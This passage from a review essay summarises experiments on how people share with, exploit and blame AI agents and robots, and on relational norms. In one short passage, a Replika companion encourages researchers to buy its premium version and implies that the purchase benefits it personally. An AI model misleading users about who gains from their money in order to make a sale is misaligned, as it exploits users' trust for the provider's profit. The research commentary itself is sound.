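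Rejecting $2 costs the receiver $2 in either case, so the difference must come from how the offer was made. In Rabin's model, a random draw is neither kind nor unkind, and a receiver would accept any offer it produced. Blount's receivers still rejected some low random offers. A likely reason is that people dislike getting much less than another person, whoever is responsible.

Blount's experiment concerned only stingy offers. *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) also tested responses to kindness, using the *moonlighting game*. Both players start with 12 points. The first player can take as many as 6 points from the second or give the second as many as 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. The second player can then send points back or spend points to punish the first player, who loses three points for each one spent. In one version of the experiment the first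 player chose the opening move, and in the other a random device chose it.

If the second player receives the largest possible gift, the first player has 6 points and the second has 30, so sending back 12 would leave each with 18. If that gift were chosen at random, a second player who wanted only equal payoffs would still send back 12, while one who cared only about the first player's kindness would send back nothing. Falk and colleagues found that intentions affected both rewards and punishments, so concern about payoffs can't be the whole explanation. But theories based only on intentions did not fit their data either, so people seem to respond to both.

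A program falls between a person and a random device. It can respond to its partner's moves, but many people doubt that it intends anything by its own. An experimenter who replaces a human player with a program must also decide what happens to the money it wins, and this strongly affects how people treat the program.

### Who gets the machine's money

Von Schenk and colleagues examined the instructions for 160 experiments on cooperation between people and machines and found that 132 didn't tell participants what would happen to the machine's earnings. To find out how much this matters, they then ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions.

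Some participants played a dictator game, in which they made 30 choices between two divisions of money, one better for themselves and the other more generous to their partner. The researchers paid out one choice at random. Others moved second in a reciprocity game, in which the first player could either accept a fixed division or let the second player choose between two others. Letting the second player choose was kind if the first player gave up a better payoff by doing so and the second player gained, and unkind if the first player gained and the second lost.

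The machine imitated human first players, using an algorithm trained on the choices of participants who had played with other people. The next table shows how often participants shared in the two games combined.

| Partner | What participants learned about the partner's earnings | How often they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner receives them | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another person, not involved in the game, receives them | 24.3% |
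| Machine | The programmer receives them | 23.5% |
| Machine | Nothing | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine keeps them | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody receives them | 9.4% |

Participants shared slightly less when a machine stood between them and a human recipient, and much less when there was no human recipient. The study varied who benefits from the machine's earnings, but the algorithm chose its moves the same way in every machine group, so the fall in sharing from about 24% to 9.4% can't be a response to worse motives. Sharing with a machine whose earnings go to nobody means giving up money for no one's benefit, so it isn't surprising that most people declined.

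To separate reciprocity from general generosity, von Schenk and colleagues estimated how much weight players gave to their partner's payoff:

player's utility = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff

The weight *w* includes β if the player is ahead of the partner and α if the player is behind. In the reciprocity game, it also includes γ after a kind move or δ after an unkind one. With a human partner, the estimates were 0.35 for β, −0.07 for α, 0.13 for γ and 0.10 for δ.

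A player who puts weight *w* on the partner's payoff will give up £*w*/(1 − *w*) to raise that payoff by £1. In the dictator game, a player who is ahead of a human partner has a weight of 0.35 and so would pay about 53p. In the reciprocity game, the player would pay about 92p after a kind move, when the weight is 0.48, and about 82p after an unkind one, when it is 0.45. People treated kind partners only slightly better than unkind ones, and the researchers interpret the positive δ as general concern for the partner's payoff.

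When a person received the machine's earnings, γ and δ were similar to the estimates for human partners, and β was about 0.25. In the other three machine groups, β was between −0.01 and 0.05, γ between −0.06 and 0.007, and δ between −0.06 and −0.03. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that reciprocity disappeared. A safer conclusion would be that players stopped caring about the partner's payoff in general, because even with human partners, γ exceeded δ by only 0.03, so responses to kind and unkind moves already differed little.

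The researchers also sorted players into types. With a human partner, 73% belonged to a type that disliked being ahead and returned kindness, and 11% to a type that the paper calls "spiteful" because its members wanted to be ahead of their partner. The "spiteful" share rose to 55% with a machine partner whose earnings went to nobody, though the label hardly fits players for keeping money that no one else would have received.

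Participants who weren't told where the money went could form their own beliefs about it. After playing, 41.9% of them said nobody received it. Von Schenk and colleagues gave the same instructions to 150 people who didn't play, and only 18.2% of them thought so. Players had a reason to prefer this belief, since it meant their selfish choices had hurt no one. They may have held it while they were choosing, or adopted it afterwards to excuse what they had done.

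Outside the laboratory, money spent on an AI product usually goes to its provider, but the product may suggest that it benefits itself. Von Schenk and colleagues asked a new Replika companion whether they should buy the premium version. It encouraged them to and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT avoided recommending a purchase and said that the payments didn't benefit it personally. In the experiment, people gave little to a machine that kept its own earnings, so Replika's appeal may work mainly on users who already feel close to it.

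### Exploiting machines that cooperate

Jurgis Karpus and colleagues tested whether people cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect. In the nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), participants played with either a human or an AI agent in four classic games and a new one about reciprocity. They expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but returned the agents' cooperation less often and exploited them more.

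Participants evidently expected the AI agents to cooperate, but felt less bound to return the cooperation than they would have with a person. Those who defected were therefore taking advantage of the cooperation they expected. Distrust can't explain this, because a distrustful player defects to protect herself from a partner she expects to defect.

*The art of compensation* describes similar results from other experiments. In an honesty experiment, people cheated more against machines than against other people. In another, groups of six had to avoid a shared loss, and some groups included three AI agents that had avoided it in earlier games. These mixed groups succeeded no more often than all-human groups, but their human members ended up with more money on average.

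The tendency to exploit machines isn't universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared players in the United States and Japan and found that Japanese players treated artificial agents much as they treated people. Any general explanation of the tendency therefore has to allow for culture. The paper also distinguishes between knowing that a partner is artificial and being unsure. People tend to cooperate less when they know, but when they are unsure, machines can get them to cooperate over repeated rounds, as the program S# did in the last study by Crandall and colleagues.

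The difference may be partly because people feel less guilty about taking advantage of a machine. In the first study in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux, Kim and colleagues, 2022), 128 people imagined getting a restaurant bill that was too low from either a waitress or an AI system. On a scale from 1 (would definitely take advantage of the mistake) to 7 (definitely would not), the average answer was 5.00 for the waitress and 4.12 for the AI system.

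In the second study, 303 people imagined leaving a shop and then finding that they had paid $1.69 for a $16.90 item. The shop had used a human cashier, an AI checkout or an ordinary self-checkout machine. Participants rated how likely they would be to report the error and how guilty they would feel if they didn't, on seven-point scales.

| Who or what made the mistake | Intention to report it | Expected guilt |
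|---|---|---|
| Human cashier | 5.60 | 5.52 |
| AI checkout | 5.03 | 5.10 |
| Self-checkout machine | 4.48 | 4.83 |

Participants thought the shop equally likely to discover the error in all three cases, so fear of getting caught doesn't explain the differences. Expected guilt statistically accounted for much of the gap between the human cashier and the machines, but not for the gap between the two kinds of machine, where expected guilt did not differ significantly.

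A third study asked 147 people how similar AI is to a human or a machine. Those who considered it more like a human were more willing to report a mistake by an AI checkout, but differences in this view explained only about 4.5% of the variation in willingness.

A billing mistake isn't a favour, so reporting it is honesty rather than reciprocity. The experiment still helps to interpret the results on sharing, because the shop loses the same amount whether a person or a machine makes the mistake. People seem to feel less obliged when they deal with a machine, even if somebody else bears the loss. But customers may also worry that an employer will hold a waitress responsible for the missing money, which can't happen to a machine. All three studies measured what people said they would do, and people may act less honestly than they say they would.

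### Repaying a robot's deference

Earlier experiments had found that people also reciprocate by giving more weight to advice from someone who has followed theirs. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) tested whether people do the same for iCub, a humanoid robot.

Participants saw two red discs flash on a tablet and estimated the distance between them. They then saw their partner's estimate and chose a final answer anywhere between the two estimates. One group had met iCub beforehand and believed it was their partner, while the other believed their partner was a computer. In fact, the same algorithm produced the partner's estimates for both groups, and it was more accurate than any participant.

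At first, participants moved 35% of the way towards the robot's estimate on average, compared with 26% for the computer's. Participants and partners then took turns to make the final decision. The partner moved a long way towards the participant's estimate in one condition and much less in the other. Participants gave slightly less weight to the more deferential partner, whether it was the robot or the computer, although neither difference was statistically significant. If they had been repaying deference, they would have given that partner more weight.

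Zonca and colleagues still see signs of reciprocity in how people treated the robot. When the robot deferred to participants, the participants' own first estimates became less accurate, which the researchers interpret as a loss of confidence in the robot. But participants gave its estimates no less weight in their final answers, which they believed it could see. They may have been hiding their doubts out of consideration for it. The absence of a change is weak evidence for this, and people may have kept the weighting they had already settled on.

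Deference is also a difficult favour to test, because a partner that defers may seem unsure of its own judgement. Delivering early, by contrast, doesn't make a wholesaler seem less competent. A robot might get more in return if it helped in a way that didn't suggest incompetence.

The experiment ended with a version of the last-round test, this time for people. Participants learned that their partner would make 11 final decisions, then they would make 11, and then the experiment would end, so they no longer had a reason to keep the partner's goodwill. The weight they gave the robot's estimates fell by 3.4 percentage points, as one would expect if some of their earlier consideration had been self-interested. The weight they gave the computer's estimates fell by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But the two falls didn't differ significantly from each other, so the result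 doesn't show that people treated the robot as more of a social partner than the computer.

### Judged ability and judged intent

Psychologists distinguish two judgements that people make about anyone they meet. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026) describes *warmth* as a judgement of someone's intentions, such as whether they are friend or foe, and *competence* as a judgement of their ability to act on them. The two roughly correspond to intention and capacity. People's trust in each other appears to depend more on warmth than on competence.

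*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies which found that people also judge AI systems by their warmth and competence. Participants saw a system as warmer if it pursued interests that matched people's own, and as more competent if it worked without human direction. In a prisoner's dilemma with a deep-learning system, both judgements predicted participants' willingness to cooperate with it.

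People can therefore regard an artificial agent as capable without regarding it as well-meaning. But they can also judge an agent to be warm without thinking it intends to reciprocate. A navigation app may seem warm because its goal matches the driver's, although it returns no favours. An agent that reciprocates out of self-interest could seem warm for years while its interests coincided with its partner's. To find out whether people think an agent intends to reciprocate, a researcher would have to ask them why they think it returned a particular favour.

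*Beyond responsiveness*, a study of AI learning devices, cites evidence that as people continue to use a humanlike AI, its warmth increasingly affects how favourably they rate it, while its competence matters less. Most of the experiments on cooperation last only a few minutes, so they may underestimate how much warmth matters to someone who talks to the same companion every day.

Cooperative behaviour also affects how wrong people think it is to harm an artificial agent. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis showed 1,163 people in the United States 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which of each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random on 11 features, of which each participant saw seven. This design, a *conjoint experiment*, lets researchers estimate each feature's effect separately.

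The next table shows how much each feature increased the chance that participants would choose a being. Unless otherwise noted, the comparison is between a being that had the feature "to a great extent" and one that didn't have it at all.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions in others | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
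| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Behaves autonomously | 11 |
| Communicates in human language | 11 |
| Provides companionship (compared with other purposes) | 8 to 12 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |
| Uses intelligence to achieve goals (compared with "somewhat") | 8 |

All 11 features increased moral consideration, and cooperation had more effect than language or autonomy. But the description of cooperation covered only how much the being cooperated with humans, not why it did so or whether it was returning anyone's cooperation. So it would fit a being that helped everyone unconditionally just as well as a reciprocator. The first feature in the table comes closest to describing a motive, since a being that acts on moral judgements has a reason for behaving well. Its large effect fits the idea that people care about such reasons, though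 participants may also have assumed that a moral being would be less dangerous.

The design measures comparisons, and participants had to choose one being from each pair even if they thought it wouldn't be wrong to harm either. An 18-point increase therefore doesn't mean that 18% more people believe a cooperative machine has moral status. Participants also gave up nothing to protect an imaginary being, unlike people who share real money with a machine.

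### Averages across many experiments

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, combined 146 studies comparing how people respond to human and artificial partners. They included only studies in which both kinds of partner performed equally well. They ran their search in February 2024, so most of the agents were probably robots, scripted programs or characters controlled by a hidden person, and few can have resembled today's chatbots.

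The review measures differences in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean a weaker response to artificial partners. For prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in dictator games, the average difference was −0.65. If responses follow a normal distribution, about 74% of people with a human partner were more prosocial than the average person with an artificial one. The average difference in moral engagement, which includes moral acts and feelings of guilt, was −0.38. The first average comes from only nine studies and the second from only eight, but the results within each group were fairly consistent.

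Participants also judged artificial partners to be less likeable (−0.35) and less competent (−0.46) than human partners, although performance was the same. Both differences were significant when the two kinds of partner looked different, but not when they looked alike. Participants also attributed less responsibility to artificial partners, but this difference was not significant in laboratory studies with real-time interactions.

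People trusted artificial partners about as much as human ones. The difference was −0.02 for trusting behaviour, such as taking a risk that depended on the partner, and −0.11 for self-reported trust. This fits Karpus and colleagues' finding that people expected AI agents to cooperate. Relying on someone requires confidence in what they will do rather than the concern for their welfare needed to share money with them.

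Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in *strategic economic behaviour*, meaning choices in games where each player has to anticipate the other's moves. The average difference was −0.09 across 13 studies, and their analysis favoured no difference over some difference by about four to one. This seems to conflict with the experiments on exploitation. Part of the explanation may be that self-interest gives people a reason to cooperate with any partner that can respond, whereas they gain nothing from being generous in a dictator game.

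An average across different games can also hide opposite effects. If people return less kindness to machines but also punish them less for stingy offers, they will cooperate less in one game and accept more offers in another, and the two differences could cancel out. Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare studies by who received the artificial partner's earnings. Participants in most experiments aren't told, so many may have believed that nobody got the money, and that belief may explain some of the gap in prosocial behaviour.

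## How people blame an artificial agent

People share less with a machine than with a person, but they may still object when a machine fails to return a favour. Suppose an office uses a software assistant to prepare reports. One user, Nadia, gives up her lunch hour to retype figures the assistant can't read, so that it can finish another team's report on time. A month later she needs a report urgently, but her request stays at the back of the queue. A colleague might think this was wrong without blaming the assistant.

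### Wrongness, blame and the path model

People judge acts as wrong and blame agents for them. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, point out that people justify the two judgements differently. Someone can call an act "just wrong" without giving a reason, but anyone who blames a person should be ready to explain why, for instance because she knew what would happen or could have stopped it. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the same theory, traces this demand for evidence to the harm blame can do to the wrongdoer, the critic and the community.

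The theory's *path model* sets out the questions that lead an observer to blame someone:

1. Did an event violate a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were its reasons? The better they justify the act, the less blame the agent gets.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented the event, and could it have?

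Ability and intention therefore matter at different points in a judgment of blame. Suppose a man sends his sister nothing for her birthday. If he forgot, observers ask whether he should have remembered and could have, and they blame him less if a head injury has damaged his memory. If he remembered and decided to send nothing, they ask about his reasons instead.

"Intentionally" has its everyday sense here, so an agent that intends to reciprocate can still intentionally delay returning a favour, for instance because something more urgent has come up.

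Intentions and reasons also affect whether people judge an act to be wrong. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues that people use "morally wrong" almost only for intentional acts. In a random sample of 100 uses of the phrase in American English, only one referred to something arguably unintentional. Malle adds that it is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

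Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replies that observers may work through the questions in both directions, not just one, and may do so repeatedly as they imagine how things could have gone differently. Someone already inclined to blame the assistant might then conclude that it could have remembered Nadia's help.

### Three failures to return a favour

Nadia's request might have stayed at the back of the queue because the assistant keeps no record of who has helped it. Its failure to return her favour would then be unintentional, so the observer asks whether it should and could have acted differently. Without a memory it couldn't, so it should get little blame. It should get more if it could have saved a note about her help but didn't, because it was able to prevent the failure at that earlier point.

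The assistant may instead remember her help, but its provider forbids it to change the order of requests. How the model applies then depends on how the provider enforces the rule. If the software blocks any change to the queue, the assistant is unable to help her and gets little blame. If it could change the queue but follows an instruction not to, it leaves her request where it is on purpose, and the instruction is its reason. Most observers would probably accept that reason, as they would from a clerk whose manager had forbidden queue-jumping, and would again assign little blame.

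In the third case, the assistant remembers her help, has permission to move her request and declines to. The observer now considers its reasons. If it gave priority to a report that a hospital needed that afternoon, it was justified. If it declined only because it gained nothing by helping her, it should get more blame than in the other two cases.

All this assumes that the assistant owed Nadia something. An observer who thinks office software owes its users nothing in return will see no violated norm and stop at the first question. Whether people expect something in return depends on the kind of relationship.

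These are predictions, and none of the experiments described below involved an unreturned favour. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes the closest evidence, a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager. People blamed robots more when the failure seemed to come from lack of effort than from lack of ability. This fits the difference between an assistant that declines to return a favour and one that can't remember it.

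### Eighteen violations by people and machines

In *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, Maninger and Shank (2022) compared how people blame humans and machines for six types of wrongdoing: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. They adapted 18 short descriptions of human wrongdoing so that a machine could be the culprit, and later dropped one that hardly anyone considered a violation. In one description, a trainer jabs a dog to make it do tricks, and in the machine version a dog-training robot does the same.

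In the better controlled of their two studies, 281 people each read about either humans or machines. The average ratings were:

| Judgement | Human | Artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act (five-point scale) | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Blame of the agent (five-point scale) | 3.88 | 2.34 |
| Agent's ability to change the outcome (four-point scale) | 3.60 | 2.01 |
| Share of acts judged intentional | 81.7% | 44.2% |

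The difference between robots and people was about ten times as large for blame as for wrongness. Participants thought it nearly as bad for a robot to jab a dog as for a person to, but were much less inclined to hold the robot responsible. The difference in wrongness was clearest for harm and subversion. For example, participants saw nothing morally wrong in 39% of their ratings of a machine defying authority, such as by turning its back while its user questioned its work, compared with 18% for a person.

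In the paper's analysis, ability and intention both predicted blame, but ability predicted it less strongly for artificial agents than for people. Intention predicted it about equally for both, except for unfairness, where it mattered more for artificial agents. These results don't support the abstract's claim that blame of artificial agents rests more on their ability and intention for every type of violation except harm. For harm, neither difference was significant, but this is weak evidence that harm differs from other violations, because the estimate for ability was in the same direction as the overall estimate and was based on far fewer ratings.

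The analysis does support a simpler explanation of the gap. Participants thought that machines had less ability to change the outcome and less often acted intentionally, and both beliefs went with lower blame. Once Maninger and Shank allowed for these and the other parts of the path model, the difference between machines and people became small. Machines then got slightly more blame than people for unfairness and slightly less for betrayal. (The betrayals were of groups, as when a robotic mascot booed its own school's team, so they are a poor guide to how people judge disloyalty to a partner.)

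Participants rated blame before they answered the questions about ability and intention, so some may have chosen answers that justified their blame ratings. This would be consistent with Spellman's reply.

### Guilty minds

Many philosophers consider it absurd to blame a robot because they think blame only makes sense for a moral agent. Stuart and Kneer report, however, that roughly 60 to 70% of participants in several experiments by Bertram Malle and his collaborators were comfortable blaming artificial agents. To find out why, Stuart and Kneer tested whether people attribute guilty states of mind to robots, such as knowing about a risk and taking it anyway.

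The 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. The outcome also varied. Either a dry season made many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

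Participants considered the act equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot did it. Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew, which accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained. The kind of agent accounted for only about 4%. In most versions, participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human. They attributed about as much knowledge and desire to pollute to the robot as to the human and the company.

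Stuart and Kneer then asked whether people meant this literally. Participants could agree or disagree that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information, or that he was aware. They did not prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people literally attribute knowledge to it. But the story had stated that Jarvis knew, so participants may only have been repeating what they had read.

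Most surprisingly, the robot got *less* blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Humans usually get more blame when their actions cause harm. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people blame the same reckless act more harshly when the harm is severe, while judgements of wrongness depend largely on the agent's state of mind. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when someone has been hurt, people look for a human to hold responsible and so play down the robot's guilt. But they didn't ask participants whom else they blamed, and the effect was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

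A further experiment with a similar story gives more reason for doubt. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart found that the outcome did not significantly affect how much 347 people blamed the robot. This time Jarvis was always a robot aware of a 20% risk of pollution, but its mental capacity varied. The simplest version had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. A more capable version also had those two concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most capable also had something like emotions.

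People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two and were much less likely to agree that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. Adding emotions made no significant difference. People judged the act about equally wrong in all three cases. If this carries over to returned favours, Nadia's colleagues would blame an assistant less if it had no concept of a favour, even if they were just as unhappy about how it treated her. But the more capable robots differed from the simplest in several ways, so we can't tell from the experiment whether their extra concepts or their grasp of other minds made the difference.

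*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) tested displays of emotion more directly. A small humanoid robot told participants that it had once seen a runaway train carrying four miners. The robot could have switched the train to a side track, killing one miner instead, but it hadn't. One version of the robot reported this flatly. The other said that it felt guilty and ashamed, looked down and turned its eyes blue. The paper reports two online studies, with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, and a laboratory study in which 106 people each sat alone with the robot.

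Participants thought the emotional robot was better able to think and plan, as well as to feel. But in the main analyses of all three studies, neither judgement predicted how much they blamed it. The two judgements together helped predict punishment in the online studies, but not in the laboratory. Despite the paper's title, participants didn't favour punishment over blame. Among the Americans, average blame for the deaths was 3.13 on a seven-point scale and average support for punishment was 2.64.

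Lee and colleagues suggest that people may punish a robot because it seems to lack feeling. An additional analysis of the American results suggests the opposite, as people who saw more feeling in the robot supported more punishment. Whether the Americans agreed with the robot's choice had a clearer influence on how much they blamed it. Those who would have switched the track gave it an average blame rating of 3.01, compared with 2.18 among those who would have done the same as the robot. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, capacity affected whether the robot could understand the risk it was taking. In Lee and colleagues' study, every participant heard the robot explain both options and their consequences, which may be why further signs of a mind had little effect.

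### More blame than a human, or less

In some experiments, people have blamed machines as much as humans, or more. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) asked 628 people in three studies about cases where a human and a machine each acted independently and harm resulted, for example in driving, medicine or war. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, and they blamed machines as much as humans for doing so.

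Dawtry and Callan (2024) found in *Hazardous machinery* that people can blame an artificial agent more just because it is called a robot. In one study, 145 people read about accidents, such as a metal rod impaling a car worker. They blamed an "autonomous robot" 0.29 points more on a seven-point scale than a "machine" in otherwise identical accidents. They also thought the robot was more capable of things like self-control, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame.

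| Study | Comparison | What participants read | Blame of the artificial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maninger and Shank | Human | One-sentence scenes of wrongdoing | Much lower |
| Stuart and Kneer | Human or company | A risky decision, with the agent's knowledge stated | Somewhat lower |
| Meier and colleagues | Human | Human and machine acting independently | About equal |
| Dawtry and Callan | Non-autonomous machine | Accidents at work and elsewhere | Slightly higher |

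Dawtry and Callan's result doesn't conflict with the others, because a robot can get more blame than a simpler machine and still get less than a person. In the remaining three studies, the gap in blame between machines and people is smaller when the story makes it clearer that the machine acted on its own. Maninger and Shank mostly left it to participants to guess whether the machine acted intentionally, and participants judged more than half the time that it hadn't. Stuart and Kneer told participants what the robot knew and that it made its own decisions. The path model predicts this pattern, although other differences between the studies could contribute to it.

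Blame also depends on the norm people apply to the agent. Stuart and Kneer review experiments with the *trolley problem*, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. People tended to blame humans more for diverting it and machines more for failing to, seemingly because they expect a machine to save the larger number. These experiments don't show that people generally blame machines more for omissions, including unreturned favours, since people may not expect a machine to return a favour.

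Studies of car accidents have had mixed results. Stuart and Kneer cite two in which people blamed an automated driver more than a human one. One proposed explanation is that people sympathise with the human driver. But Dawtry and Callan describe a study by Li and colleagues in which participants blamed a self-driving car less than the driver of an ordinary car. Those participants also judged the manufacturer and the government, whose blame rose most when the car drove itself. People may blame the machine less when they can also blame others, but testing this would require an experiment that varied who else participants could blame.

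### Dividing blame with users and providers

If people had a fixed amount of blame to give out, blaming a machine more would mean blaming someone else less. Providers might then benefit from making their products seem more like agents. Kneer and Stuart warn of this because participants tended to blame the farming company less when its robot was more capable. That trend fell just short of significance, but participants did judge the company's decision significantly less wrong and less reckless.

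These results have another explanation. The questions were about the company's decision to let Jarvis manage the fields, and it is more careless to give that job to a robot that has no concept of pollution. People may therefore have blamed the company less because it chose a better robot, rather than because they shifted blame to the robot.

Dawtry and Callan found no sign that blame shifts from humans to robots. In one study, participants blamed a manager responsible for safety almost equally for an accident whether the device involved was called a "robot" or a "machine" (the difference was 0.03 points). But the label also barely changed how much they blamed the device itself, so any shift away from the manager would have been hard to detect. In another study, participants blamed a more sophisticated military robot more for a civilian's death, but they did not blame the humans responsible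 for the robot any less.

In the third study by Meier and colleagues, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. The two parties acted independently, so either one's conduct could explain the harm on its own. A safety manager, by contrast, has a duty to keep the machine from hurting anyone, and the machine's failure doesn't excuse the manager from that duty. An agent's provider is usually closer to the manager's position because it can change how the agent behaves, so it would keep its share of the blame even if people also blamed the agent.

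The path model also suggests asking the same questions about each party separately. If the provider of Nadia's assistant left out memory to save on storage, it did so intentionally, and observers will ask whether the saving was a good enough reason. If her office switched the memory off to protect confidential figures, the office made the choice and has a better reason. A provider that forbids changes to the queue also acts intentionally, and it will seem more justified if it wants to treat all users fairly than if it wants to sell priority.

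When the assistant itself declines to help, its provider probably made no decision about Nadia. Observers then have to ask whether the provider should and could have prevented the refusal. The provider would find it hard to claim that it couldn't have done so if its own tests had shown the assistant ignoring people who helped it.

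## How the type of relationship changes the blame

In the path model, blame starts from a violated norm, and the norms for returning a favour depend on the relationship. Suppose Nadia had given up her lunch hour for a close friend instead of the office's software assistant, and the friend ignored her when she needed help a month later. Most people would think the friend had let her down. If she had instead done a small kindness for a shopkeeper, many would think he owed her only what she had paid for.

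### Communal and exchange relationships

In 1979 the psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished two sets of rules for giving and receiving help. A 2025 paper on AI by Earp, Clark and colleagues bases much of its account on this distinction. In a *communal relationship*, such as a close friendship, people help because the other person needs it or to show concern, and they don't expect a particular benefit in return. In an *exchange relationship*, such as between a customer and a seller, people keep track of what each has given and expect a comparable benefit back.

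People help each other in both kinds of relationship, but exchange partners keep track of benefits, while communal partners keep track of needs. Communal partners try to meet each other's needs as far as they are able and have taken on responsibility for each other. If a woman is ill for a year, a friend may drive her to hospital thirty times without either of them thinking she owes thirty lifts in return, whereas a taxi driver would expect to be paid for each trip.

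An unreturned favour breaks different rules in exchange and communal relationships. In an exchange relationship, it is wrong to keep a benefit without repaying it. In a communal relationship, it is wrong to ignore a need that one could have met, even if the other person has never had occasion to help.

Friends often avoid repaying favour for favour. Some people, however, apply both sets of rules to their friendships, especially if they feel insecure in close relationships. Societies also differ in where they apply each set. Earp and colleagues contrast neighbours in a Chinese farming community, who may look after each other without keeping track of favours, with neighbours in a city apartment block, who may be more transactional.

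### The relational norms model

Few relationships follow only one rule. A parent cares for a child but also has authority over her, and a boss has authority over an employee but also owes him wages. The *relational norms model* describes each relationship by how strongly people expect it to serve, or not to serve, four functions:

- *Care*: meeting each other's needs without asking for repayment.
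- *Transaction*: keeping track of benefits and repaying them fairly.
- *Hierarchy*: coordinating people with unequal authority, as when an employee follows a boss's instructions.
- *Mating*: finding and keeping sexual partners, and possibly raising children with them.

These shared expectations are *relational norms*. Those for the first two functions are the *care norm* and the *transaction norm*.

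Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, measured such expectations in the United States. They asked 423 people, representative of the country by age, race and gender, to imagine the best possible version of each of 20 relationships and rate how much it should serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). In this version of the model, they called the transaction function "reciprocity" and defined it broadly, as coordination between people of similar standing. The next table gives the average ratings for three of the relationships.

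| Relationship | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |
| Housemates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |

(The −14 for romantic partners follows from their reported average of 64.6 across the four functions.)

Participants disagreed more about reciprocity between bosses and employees (the ratings had a standard deviation of 59) than between housemates (22). Many must have thought that bosses and employees should deal with each other reciprocally, and many others that they should not.

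The researchers then recruited 1,320 other people, who knew nothing about the four functions, and assigned each one of ten relationships. Participants rated how morally wrong 12 everyday acts would be in that relationship, from 0 to 100. One act was an employee refusing a reasonable order from a boss, and another was someone repeatedly checking a phone while a romantic partner tells a sad story. The researchers had selected the acts from 86 candidates, using 15 trained judges' ratings of how much each act would undermine each function in any relationship.

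The more the first group expected a relationship to serve a function, the more wrong the second group thought it was to undermine that function in that relationship. On their own, these norms explained 30% of the variation in wrongness ratings. Ratings of how unlikely the acts were explained 8%, so participants were not just condemning acts that surprised them.

Earp and colleagues also compared the norms with genetic relatedness, social closeness and interdependence as predictors of wrongness. In an analysis of average ratings, a model with the norms explained 69% of the variation, while a model with any one of the three alternatives explained 44%. None of the alternatives was significantly related to wrongness, so the 44% presumably came from other measures that the models shared, and the norms seem to have added about 25 percentage points.

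### The exception for reciprocity

The model failed for reciprocity, the function closest to returning favours. The researchers compared all 45 pairs of the ten relationships, testing whether pairs that differed more in people's expectations also differed more in their wrongness ratings. They did for mating (a correlation of 0.69), care (0.50) and hierarchy (0.29, borderline significant). For reciprocity, the correlation was −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero.

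Earp and colleagues suggest that their "reciprocity" mixed tit-for-tat repayment with the mutual care that friends and partners expect of each other. The ratings in the table support this. Romantic partners scored 85 for reciprocity and housemates 87, but housemates who split the rent are doing something different from partners who nurse each other through illness. If participants had different things in mind for the two relationships, their ratings couldn't predict how wrong leaving a bill unpaid would be in each.

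The later version of the model separates them by replacing reciprocity with transaction. That is a sensible change, but the 2021 results can't confirm it. They better support predictions about someone who neglects a friend's needs than predictions about someone who fails to repay a debt. They also don't directly show how people blame sellers, because the customer-seller relationship was among the 20 that people rated for expectations but not among the ten they judged for wrongness.

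### From wrongness to blame

Participants in the 2021 study judged acts, not the people who did them. The group later extended the model in a preprint, *How social relationships shape praise and blame* (2025). Earp and colleagues report that relational norms again predicted other people's moral judgments better than relatedness, closeness or interdependence did.

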